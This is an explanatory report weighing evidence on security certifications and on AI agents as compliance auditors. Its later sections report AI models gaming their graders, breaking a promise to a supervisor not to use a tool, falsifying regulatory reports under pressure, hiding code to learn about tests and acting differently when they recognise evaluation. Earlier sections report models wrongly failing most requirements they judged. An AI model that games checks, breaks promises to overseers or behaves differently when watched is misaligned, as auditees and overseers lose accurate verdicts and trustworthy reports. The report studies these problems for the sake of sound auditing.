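Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to solve the timing problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much security a firm has but has no other connection to its incidents. A lottery for free firewalls would be ideal. If winners were 50 percentage points more likely than losers to have a firewall, and 5 points less likely to be breached, the firewall must have cut the risk by 10 points for the firms that got one because they won. It wouldn't matter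 that some losers had bought firewalls after an attack, because the comparison is between winners and losers, and chance decided who won.

The Israeli government issued a guidance document of more than 140 pages in June 2017, but no lottery determined which firms would follow it. A mandatory survey in 2020 and 2021 asked firms whether they knew of the guidance and had implemented it, and 2,020 of the 2,500 firms that received the survey answered. Gandal and colleagues analysed the 993 that knew of the guidance, including 384 that said they had implemented it fully. They reasoned that those 384 had probably strengthened their defences before the 12 months for which the survey counted incidents.

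The survey listed 20 precautions, and the average firm had 15. Gandal and colleagues singled out six basic ones: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. They then estimated two equations:

precautions = δ × (implemented the guidance) + firm characteristics

incident = β × (precautions predicted by the first equation) + firm characteristics

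The characteristics include size, revenue, industry and use of cloud services, which stand in for how attractive the firm is to attackers. The estimate of β changes sign when the instrument comes in:

| Change in precautions | Change in incident probability, no instrument | Change with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| One more of the 20 precautions | +2.3 points | −4.7 points |
| All six basic precautions | +9.5 points | −37.9 points |

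The last figure means that the probability of an incident falls from 80% to 42% for large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services and sell online.

After adjustment for firm characteristics, the estimates imply that firms that had implemented the guidance were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to report an incident and 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic precautions. If the precautions explain the whole difference in incidents, having all six must reduce the chance of reporting one by 5.8 divided by 0.154, or about 38 points. This striking result comes from a small difference in incidents, and the division magnifies any error in that difference.

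The estimate is correspondingly uncertain, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval, calculated from its standard error, that runs from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5. The model also applies the same 38-point fall to every firm. That can't be right for all of them, because for a firm with none of the risky characteristics it predicts an incident probability of 26% without the six precautions and minus 12% with them.

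The survey also counted failed attacks as well as successful breaches. It asked whether the firm had "to handle any cyber security attacks", and its explanation to firms included failed attempts. Only about 10% of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. A firewall that blocks an attack before anyone notices would reduce this count, but better monitoring could increase it by revealing attacks that other firms miss. So the study measures how often firms had to deal with attackers, which is related to how often attackers got in but not the same.

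The biggest doubt concerns the instrument. Gandal and colleagues don't believe that every firm that answered "fully" had followed all 140 pages. They treat the answer as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only by leading firms to adopt precautions. This is hard to accept, because a vigilant firm may also train its staff better, check its suppliers, and close old accounts sooner, and a list of 20 yes-or-no questions wouldn't fully capture these habits. If it does these things, the calculation wrongly attributes their effects to the six precautions.

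Among the firms in Gandal and colleagues' data that had all six basic precautions, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance reported an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since the second group may have added its precautions after an attack. But the first group may equally have run the same precautions better.

They acknowledge that the instrument is imperfect, because some firms may have implemented the guidance after an attack. This would make the precautions look less effective than they are, so they call their estimate conservative. But the estimate doesn't account for the other habits of vigilant firms, which would bias it in the opposite direction. The study makes it more likely that basic precautions help and shows how badly a raw correlation can mislead, but its estimate of the size of the benefit is unreliable.

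### Symbolic adoption in American hospitals

Two firms can give the same answers on a questionnaire but differ greatly in practice. Symbolic adoption means adopting a safeguard for appearance or to meet a requirement, without building it into daily work. A hospital that buys an intrusion detection system to satisfy a regulator but never assigns anyone to read the alerts has adopted it symbolically.

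In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues studied security technology and data breaches in US hospitals between 2005 and 2013. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, from antivirus software to iris scanners, and matched the counts with 938 publicly reported breaches. Their data covered 3,998 hospitals in the first year and 5,882 in the last. Overall, hospitals with more security technology had more breaches.

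Angst and colleagues then fitted a growth mixture model, in which hospitals belong to hidden groups whose breach risk changes differently over time. They used the breach data to estimate how likely each hospital was to belong to each group. In the version with two groups, one group's risk climbed steeply throughout the period, while the other's rose between 2005 and 2006 and then stayed roughly level. They call the first group symbolic adopters and the second substantive adopters.

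More security technology was associated with a faster rise in breach risk in the symbolic group, but had no significant effect on the trend in the substantive group. Angst and colleagues had predicted that breaches would fall in the substantive group, but breaches did not fall. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that security measures work when organisations adopt them in earnest.

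The group names also need some caution, because nobody visited the hospitals to see how staff used the technology. The model sorted hospitals by their breach histories, so a difference in breaches between the groups is expected. Group membership did fit six of seven predictions about which hospitals would adopt technology for show. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, slower to take up new technology, and part of smaller hospital groups. Contrary to the seventh prediction, teaching hospitals were more often substantive adopters. This is reasonable support for the names, but an old, small hospital might also have more breaches simply because it has old computers and little money.

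When a hospital group had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the group, on the grounds that most groups share an index of patients. A laptop stolen from a chain's head office could therefore appear as dozens of breaches. In their model, symbolic adopters' yearly risk of a breach by 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, yet only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model is right, no more than about 6% of hospitals can have been symbolic adopters.

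Kwon and Johnson (2014) dealt with timing more directly by separating hospitals that invested in security before a breach from those that invested after one. They used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance of a breach at any given time. According to Gandal and colleagues, Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have a later one. They also counted breaches more narrowly, finding 234 hospitals with a breach from 2005 to 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515 in the same databases.

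This approach removes much of the reverse causation but not the selection bias, because a hospital that spends on security before anything has gone wrong probably has managers who are careful in other ways too. Angst and colleagues ran similar tests, comparing one year's technology with a later year's breaches, and their results hardly changed. They suggest that early investment helps only substantive adopters. If so, an auditor learns little by confirming that a hospital owns an intrusion detection system, and would do better to ask who read last month's alerts and what they did about them.

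### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials covers five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and updates. The basic certificate rests on a self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Participation is voluntary, although some customers and government contracts require it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in February 2024. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) later reports a record 61,430 certificates, up 20% in a year.

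According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the figure of 92% fewer insurance claims by certified organisations comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. The insurer counted claims rather than breaches.

The main difficulty is the comparison group. Organisations without a certificate can't have the free policy, so any claims they made must have been on other policies. *Insurance Cover*, by CyberSmart, a company that helps firms get certified, says the free policy provides £25,000 of cover and is limited to organisations that have a turnover below £20 million and certify the whole organisation. Size alone could therefore produce a large gap in claims. In Coalition's US data, the smallest businesses were 79% less likely to make a claim than the largest, whatever certificates they held. Unless the insurer compared firms of similar size, much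 of the 92% could have nothing to do with security.

People also use free insurance differently from insurance they buy. A firm that has paid for a policy knows it has one, while a firm that got £25,000 of cover with a certificate may forget about it or claim on a larger policy instead. Either would reduce claims without preventing breaches. Some bias may also run in the other direction, because suppliers to the Ministry of Defence may need the certificate and are attractive targets.

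CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier figure of 80% from the NCSC's 2023 annual review. The change from 80% to 92% means that certified organisations went from a fifth of the other group's claim rate to less than a twelfth. The scheme is unlikely to have improved that much in about a year. More likely, the number of claims was small or the comparison changed. The minister nevertheless told her audience that the government could now "prove" that the scheme works.

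Better evidence comes from NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, which describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get certified and then saw around 80% fewer incidents. Because the wealth manager made the request, it is less likely that only careful firms got certified. But incidents might have fallen anyway, for example because the firms moved to safer email services or the wealth manager tightened security in other ways. A large customer could test this at fairly low cost by randomly choosing half of its suppliers to get certified this year and the other half next year, then comparing the two groups' incidents in the meantime.

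Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* reports that 82% of users surveyed for the official impact evaluation were confident that the controls protect against common threats. These users had already paid for the certificate, and most would have no way of knowing which attacks the controls had stopped.

### What the 98.5% measures

The 98.5% theoretical success rate of the Cyber Essentials controls comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues. They studied four real small businesses (a finance firm, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel), although Woods and Seymour describe the companies as hypothetical. Such and colleagues reviewed each firm's network and settings and interviewed staff to identify which vulnerabilities applied. Two researchers then independently judged whether the controls would deal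 with each one.

Of the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm, the controls would fully deal with 95 and partly with 40. The share fully dealt with is therefore 69%, much lower than the 98.5% that includes partial cases. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would remain vulnerable until the software's maker released a patch. The last two vulnerabilities were product flaws that nobody could fix.

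Such and colleagues didn't count breaches or compare certified firms with uncertified ones. They assumed that each firm followed the controls almost perfectly, and they considered only remote attacks with widely available tools, leaving out phishing, insiders and more determined attackers. So the 98.5% describes how well the controls would work against one kind of attack if a firm did everything on the list, which a certificate based on self-assessment doesn't establish.

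In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstruct 45 real breaches step by step to find where a control could have protected the organisation. Like the review of Resilience's ransomware claims, the study includes only victims, so it cannot show how often organisations with the same controls avoided a breach.

Certified organisations do sometimes get hacked, and the thesis *Mind the security gap* (2023) started from several prominent cases. Those cases alone are weak evidence about the scheme, since no safeguard stops every attack. To find out why they happened, the thesis combined a survey of large organisations, an interview with a former assessor, and a review of every question about scope and controls. It concluded that both versions of the certificate had problems in large organisations and that neither could serve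 as an independent measure of assurance, which is how a hospital would use one when choosing a payroll vendor.

### HITRUST, ISO 27001, PCI DSS and SOC 2

HITRUST, a US body whose certificate is popular in health care, has reported yearly breach rates below 1% among the environments it certifies. HITRUST counts the breaches itself, and its clients choose to be certified and choose which environment to submit. Breaches are also rare in most groups in most years. In the data of Angst and colleagues, 0.7% of all hospitals had a known breach in 2007 and 0.9% in 2010, even though a breach anywhere in a hospital group counted against every member. These figures are too old for a fair comparison with HITRUST's clients today, but they show that a rate below 1% means little without the rate for similar organisations that lack the certificate, counted in the same way.

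Two studies of ISO 27001 cited by Gandal and colleagues are not encouraging. Toftegaard (2022) found that certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that companies' share prices tended to do worse than expected when they became compliant. Neither outcome measures breaches, and investors may have disliked the cost of compliance. But if certification doesn't reliably improve technical security, it would have to prevent breaches another way, perhaps through better management of staff and suppliers.

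Businesses that handle payment cards generally have to comply with PCI DSS, which reduces self-selection but leaves few similar businesses outside the standard to compare them with. Counting how many breached companies were compliant at the time is weak evidence, because an investigator who examines a company after a breach will nearly always find some requirement it was not meeting. The same would probably be true of many companies that had not been breached. Cyentia's scans found problems at nearly every organisation, and most of those had presumably not just had a breach.

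SOC 2 is probably the hardest of the four to study. Companies seek a report because customers ask for one, so those that have one tend to be vendors that hold other people's data, which makes them attractive targets. The reports are also confidential, and a breach may begin in a system that management left out of scope.

An insurer that collects its clients' SOC 2 reports could avoid some of the problems of comparing companies with and without reports by comparing only clients that have them. It could check whether clients whose auditors noted several exceptions later made more claims than similar clients with clean reports. It would also need to compare auditors, since a careless one will find few exceptions even at a badly run company.

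## How accurate are AI agents as compliance auditors?

In published tests, AI agents have not judged controls accurately enough to audit on their own. But most of these tests used small or old models, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Nobody seems to have published a test of one on a complete security audit, so it is hard to say how much better.

Measuring an AI agent's accuracy requires correct answers to check its findings against, and companies keep their real audit files confidential. Researchers therefore tend to test agents on either an invented company or documents that human auditors have already judged.

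### An invented company with 3,497 requirements

In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) tested a team of agents on IT-Grundschutz and its catalogue of safeguards. Their answer key was a complete worked example that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes for RecPlast, a fictitious manufacturer.

GPT-4.1 first turned the catalogue and RecPlast's documents into a database of items and the links between them. The agents searched this database as they listed the company's assets, rated how much protection each needed, matched assets to the catalogue's modules, and judged whether the company met each requirement. Muth and Margraf scored every stage separately so a mistake in one would not lower the scores of the next.

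Claude 4.5 Haiku found the largest share of the right answers in three of the tasks, but more than half of what it listed did not match the key:

| Task | Right answers found | Share of its answers that matched the key |
|---|---|---|
| List 134 systems, rooms, processes and other assets | 57% | 41% |
| Find 881 dependencies between them | 70% | 44% |
| Make 137 matches between assets and catalogue modules | 74% | 39% |

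The final task was to judge 3,497 requirements as met, unmet, partly met or dispensable. GPT-4.1 did best, with 32% correct, followed by GPT-4o mini with 21% and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with 19%. RecPlast meets 2,854 of the requirements according to the answer key, so a program that always answered "met" would have scored 81.6%.

The models were mostly too strict. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, but the answer key has only 97 unmet requirements, so at least 1,537 of those answers were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku was even stricter, answering "yes" only 249 times. Muth and Margraf conclude that the models can't distinguish a document that mentions a safeguard from one that proves the company uses it, and can't serve as autonomous judges.

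That is plausible, but the 32% may partly reflect how little RecPlast's documents prove. RecPlast has no servers to inspect and no staff to interview, and the agents could not answer "cannot tell". A human auditor who found no proof in the documents would ask for more evidence, but an agent that has to pick one of four answers may reasonably pick "no".

The models are also far less capable than the best current ones. Muth and Margraf mostly chose cheap models because they wanted a system that small companies could afford. Newer models did better at some tasks. For example, GPT-4.1 matched modules to only 16 of the 84 assets that needed them, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b each did so for at least 80.

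In a real audit, however, the stages would run one after another and errors would accumulate. Suppose an agent overlooks the link between a company's payroll process and the database server it runs on. The server will not inherit payroll's high protection needs, so the auditee may never have to meet the stricter requirements that should apply to the server. The agent would not correct this error even if it judged every remaining requirement perfectly.

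### Eight small models and three real companies

In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of real security policies from certified auditors, along with the auditors' verdicts on each of the 93 controls in ISO 27002, the catalogue of safeguards that accompanies ISO 27001. For each control, software searched the policies for the five most relevant passages, and a language model decided whether the policies conformed to it.

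Negi and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer. They also varied the search method and collected 26,784 verdicts in all. The best model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with eight billion parameters, agreed with the auditors on 80.65% of controls. With the least suitable search method, it agreed on about 75.6%, so some of its errors probably occurred because the search returned the wrong passages.

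The auditors had passed 169 of the 279 controls, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them 60.6% of the time. Mistral agreed 65.6% of the time, which is only slightly better.

Negi and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of broken controls that an auditor flags) and specificity (the share of sound controls that it passes). An auditor that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Granite scored 75.0%, and four of the eight models scored below 60%.

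Sensitivity matters most to a relying party. Negi and colleagues don't report it separately, but their other scores allow a rough estimate. Granite, the best model in the test, scored 0.528 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If the scores pool all three policy sets, they are consistent with Granite flagging about 58% of the controls the auditors had failed and passing about 92% of the others.

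These errors tend to be too lenient, while the agents in the IT-Grundschutz test were too strict. The models and documents differed, but the instructions may matter as much. One version of the ReCon prompt included an instruction to answer "non-conformity" when uncertain. An instruction like that could make a model too strict instead of too lenient without making it better at reading evidence.

### How an auditor can score 96.1% and miss 20 faults

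The problem with plain accuracy gets worse when few controls are broken, as is common in a company that has prepared for its audit. Suppose an auditee has 1,000 controls, of which 50 are broken, and three auditors examine all of them:

| Auditor | Broken controls found | Broken controls missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 60% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 30 | 20 | 19 | 96.1% |
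| 90% sensitivity, 94% specificity | 45 | 5 | 57 | 93.8% |

The second auditor finds 30 of the 50 broken controls (60%) and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 sound ones (2%). It is right about 961 of the 1,000 controls, or 96.1%, which is only 1.1 percentage points better than an auditor that passes every control without checking any.

The third auditor has the lowest accuracy, but a hospital would want it to check its payroll vendor because it misses only five faults. Nobody will recheck a fault that an auditor has passed, at least until an attacker finds it, whereas someone can clear the 57 false alarms by rechecking the evidence.

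RecPlast is even more lopsided. Only 97 of its 3,497 requirements are unmet, so finding all of them instead of none would raise an agent's accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Agreement with human auditors is also a flawed measure because human auditors miss things too, and this matters more as agents improve. Suppose a human auditor found 30 of the 50 broken controls and raised no false alarms, and a researcher uses those verdicts as the answer key. An agent that makes the same mistakes will score 100%, while one that correctly finds all 50 will score 98% because its 20 extra findings count as errors.

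Kappa and balanced accuracy correct for the large number of sound controls, but not for errors in the reference answers. Negi and colleagues describe their reference answers as an expert consensus, but do not report how often the three auditors would have agreed on the same control. Testers can avoid this problem by planting known faults, because they then know the right answer without asking an auditor.

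### Stronger models and other audit tasks

Stronger models come closer to human experts on at least one related task. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compares ten models at or near the frontier that year with human experts at rating 120 excerpts for compliance with AI regulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts.

Another model in that test, o3 mini, rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it, despite instructions in the prompts meant to discourage flattery and easy agreement. Whatever its cause, this is a serious bias in an auditor. Average error would not reveal it, because a model that is one point too generous has the same average error as one that is too harsh by the same amount just as often.

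The results on software workflows were much worse. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) compared several models' checklist answers with human labels. The checklist was about the files that tell GitHub, a site for storing and developing code, how to build and release software automatically. Models were scored by F1, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every item of a given kind and labels nothing else that way. For items where the right answer was "yes", the best F1 was 0.34, from the fairly small Gemma-3. For items where it was "no", Phi-4 reached 0.35 and found 49% of those items.

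The models in that study agreed on 91% of the items about modularity, which mostly depend on how a file is laid out, but on only 55% of the items about security. Security items often depend on something outside the file, such as who can edit it or what a password in it unlocks. This suggests that models need more evidence to judge security items, as well as better reasoning.

*Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026) tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 each drafted a set of controls for an invented system under Ukrainian rules, and cybersecurity experts found the drafts satisfactory. This is encouraging, but general quality ratings don't count omissions, so a satisfactory draft can still leave out an important control.

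### Four kinds of error

An overall score also hides what went wrong, and different errors need different remedies.

Models sometimes invent evidence. Muth and Margraf found that models often made up dependencies that would be plausible at a typical company, for example by assuming that a web server must connect to a certain type of database. An auditor who knows the company could catch this, but someone skimming the report might not. The models also listed extra assets, but Muth and Margraf traced all of these to RecPlast's documents. An auditor they interviewed welcomed such extras because audits often overlook devices like internet-connected vacuum cleaners.

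Models also misread requirements or apply the wrong ones. In the IT-Grundschutz test, they confused neighbouring modules of the catalogue, including two that concern Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. A company would then face questions about the wrong product. In ReCon, the prompt contained both the requirement and the auditee's policy, and several models mistook the first for the second. Gemma 3n, for example, reported that the policy mentioned data masking (hiding sensitive values) when only the requirement did. Negi and colleagues blame both the prompt and the model, and clearer labels might help.

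A more basic error is to judge a control from its policy document alone. Negi and colleagues acknowledge that ReCon tests only whether written policies cover a requirement. At the payroll company, a model could correctly pass the written rule that accounts be closed within 24 hours, even though one account stayed open for nine days. A stronger model would also miss the open account unless it had the login records. This matters for symbolic adoption because a company that adopts safeguards for show is likely to have well-written policies.

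A model may also give different verdicts on the same evidence, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature of 0 makes the model pick the likeliest word each time, which removes most of the variation. Negi and colleagues used this setting and repeated some runs to check consistency, but they don't report how often a verdict changed. The Gemini models in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a test of automated checks on AI benchmarks, did not support a temperature of 0 and ran only once, so their results might differ on another run.

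A consistent model can still be inaccurate, because it can misread a requirement the same way every time. Changing the model can also change the verdict, even if each model is consistent. In the GitHub study, agreement between models had a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit firm that switches models from one year to the next could therefore report that a client has improved when it hasn't.

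The models' confidence scores in ReCon did not show when their verdicts were likely to be wrong. In the examples that Negi and colleagues examined, models typically gave a confidence of 90 or 95 for a pass and 30 for a fail, so the score added no information to the verdict. Gemma 3 gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. An audit firm that used these scores to choose which controls people review would leave the wrongly passed ones unchecked.

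### What scripted checks can and cannot fix

A fixed script removes some of these errors. It reads the actual setting, so it can't invent a value, and it applies the same rule on every run.

Scripts can also check agents' own work. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents repair STIG violations on Linux machines. One agent proposes a fix, two others review it, and an ordinary scanner then tests whether the machine passes the rule. The agents fixed up to 73% of the violations, using models well below the current frontier. Because success depends on the scanner's result, an agent can't make a failed repair count as a success by describing it well. But the experiment measures how well agents repair settings that a scanner has already flagged, and such repairs are easier to verify than a judgement about a recovery plan.

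A script's result depends on its list of rules, and lists differ a lot. *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment* (2026) reports that the same hardened Linux system passed 77.3% of one set of 43 rules and 67.1% of a CIS set with more than 200. The gap was far wider in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), which tested models on writing Terraform, a language for setting up cloud systems. When Claude Opus 4 was given detailed security instructions, 23.1% of its output passed a scanner called Checkov, while 92.5% passed another called Trivy. Each scanner would give the same result if rerun on the same code, but a relying party told only that the code "passed a scan" learns very little about its security.

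Rule-based scanners also miss problems that no rule covers. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) reports this problem in scanners for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Language models may recognise unfamiliar faults, but GenKubeSec, a detector built on one, could analyse only 82% of the configuration files its developers had collected because the rest were too long. An audit should count the other 18% as untested, because a summary that reports only the faults found would make those files appear fault-free.

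Combining fixed rules with a language model can reduce false alarms. In *IntelliSA* (2026), rules first flag suspicious lines in code that sets up servers, and a model trained with the help of a larger one then discards the flags that seem mistaken. Its F1 scores ranged from 77% to 88%, depending on the programming language, and were higher than those of rules or language models alone. But the model checks only what the rules have flagged, so it can't find faults they missed, and it may discard real ones. In the 1,000-control example, this approach would mainly reduce the 19 false alarms and would leave the 20 missed faults undetected.

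An audit that uses scripts wherever possible leaves the model with the hardest questions, such as whether a recovery plan is realistic. An accuracy figure that combines scripted checks with the model's checks will therefore overstate how well the model does on its own. It would be more useful to report sensitivity separately for the controls that the model judged.

### Teams that skip the review

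The usual remedy for these errors is to have a person check the output, but many teams don't. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) describes a survey of multinational companies in which 40% of compliance teams said they always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. The respondents included legal, sustainability, and health and safety staff, and guidance about what a rule requires is different from a verdict on a security control. However, the same habit of skipping review would let an agent's mistaken pass go uncorrected.

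*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, November 2026) reported that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do the checks. This is a correlation, and unchecked errors are only one possible cause. An understaffed team may skip reviews and also miss deadlines that have nothing to do with AI. Companies in heavily regulated industries have more rules to break and more reason to use AI to keep up with them. A threefold difference could also mean 2% against 6% or 20% against 60%, which would matter to a company deciding how many reviewers to hire.

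## Do agent auditors aim at passed checks rather than security?

Some agent auditors may favour passed checks over security, but the best evidence for this comes from models that write code, not from models that audit companies. An agent might pass a broken control because its developers rewarded passes in training, because someone told it to get the client through the audit, or because clients dropped a stricter product. It might also do so because none of the checks covered the fault, which would not mean that it was aiming for a pass.

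Each explanation would leave different evidence:

| Why the agent passes a broken control | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded passes | On the same files, the agent passes more broken controls after its audit training than before |
| Someone instructed it to | The instructions favour passes, and changing them changes the verdicts |
| Buyers chose the lenient product | Clients leave after harsh reports, and move to more lenient auditors |
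| The checks do not cover the fault | The agent reports the fault once it has evidence from outside the list |

More than one of these can be true of the same product. A relying party could ask to see an agent's instructions, but it will rarely learn how the developer trained the agent or why clients left.

### Rewarding only what is easy to count

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the same effort, a stronger reward for the easily measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

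As an example, suppose a human auditor spends L hours on listed checks and U hours looking for weaknesses that no check covers. Professional pride makes an hour on either task worth 15 points to the auditor, and the employer adds a bonus of b points for each hour on the list. Work also gets more tiring as the hours add up:

payoff = (15 + b)L + 15U − ½(L² + LU + U²)

The LU term means hours on one task make hours on the other more tiring. The payoff is highest when L = 10 + 4b/3 and U = 10 − 2b/3. Suppose also that ten hours on the list uncover one serious fault and ten hours beyond it uncover three.

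| Bonus per listed hour | Hours on the list | Hours beyond the list | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 3.0 |

With the largest bonus, the auditor works 50% longer and finds 25% fewer serious faults. But the bonus reduces the number of faults found only if an hour spent beyond the list finds more than twice as many as an hour spent on it, because each point of bonus adds 4/3 of an hour on the list and removes 2/3 of an hour beyond it. At a company that has left remote desktops open to the internet, the list may well be the better place to look.

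The example also illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes worse once people use it as a target. Without a bonus, hours on the list are a fair guide to an auditor's overall diligence. An auditor whose professional pride is worth 18 points an hour instead of 15 would spend 12 hours on each task instead of 10. Once some employers pay bonuses, the auditor with the most hours on the list may spend no time on anything else.

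Language models don't get tired, so the example fits the firm that sells the audit better than it fits the agent. A firm that charges a fixed price for a SOC 2 report has little reason to pay for the computing time of an open-ended search after the agent has covered the required criteria, even if the agent has no bias towards passes.

### How training can favour passes

Training can produce a similar result even without a limit on effort. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A known risk is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on the measure it is trained or judged by but fails the measure's purpose.

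Behaviour can spread this way even if nobody meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, could track how traits spread in small language models during training. The experimenters rewarded the model for the quality of its actions and constructed a separate trait that tended to go with quality. The trait became more common when its correlation with the reward was positive and less common when it was negative. The trait could not spread if no output displayed it.

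Leniency could spread among agent auditors in the same way. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for matching the verdicts in old audit files, and the human auditors passed 95% of the controls. An agent that passes doubtful controls will usually earn the reward. If the human auditors also missed some faults, the agent loses reward whenever it correctly reports one.

An agent could learn this habit without any information about who scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for a more general tendency they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader (whatever process scores its work) rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions.

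Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether a model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership when their preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then behaved as its own grader preferred, the model was following the grader. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right authority, though it did less well with a model trained to please users.

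They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
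|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Of their tests, this one is closest to compliance work, although the model was filing the reports rather than auditing them.

These results suggest that an auditor's strictness could depend on whether it expects anyone to check its work. If an accounting firm tests an agent on files with known faults and the agent recognises the test, it might find every fault and still be lenient with a real client. The results don't show that training makes models lenient, because a reward-seeking auditor would be strict if it had learned that its grader rewards finding faults, as the 9% suggests.

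The effect may also not be general. Commercial models normally go through safety training, which these versions of o3 had not. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests but mixed in the other two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar training. It may differ from o3 in how much of this training it had, so both results could be right.

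The variety of the training may matter too. Working out what the grader will reward helps an agent in nearly every setting, while a trick that fools one test rarely helps elsewhere. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If the same is true of real models, an audit agent built on a general-purpose model could inherit the tendency even if the audit firm never rewarded it for passed checks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

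### Passing the test without doing the task

Models that write code are known to game their tests. In one of the o3 transcripts that Højmark and colleagues chose as illustrations, the model added unrelated code because a hidden grading script searched for it. They also cite an independent evaluation by METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats.

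A fixed target encourages this kind of behaviour. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models had to shorten the time it takes to train an image classifier while keeping it 94% accurate. Claude Fable 5 was the best at both the task and gaming the specification. Many compliance checks also have fixed targets, such as a line in a file or an access key less than 90 days old.

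Auditors also write up their own work, which gives them another way to mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method for AI models. They had to match a recent human invention that neither had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain after allowing for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

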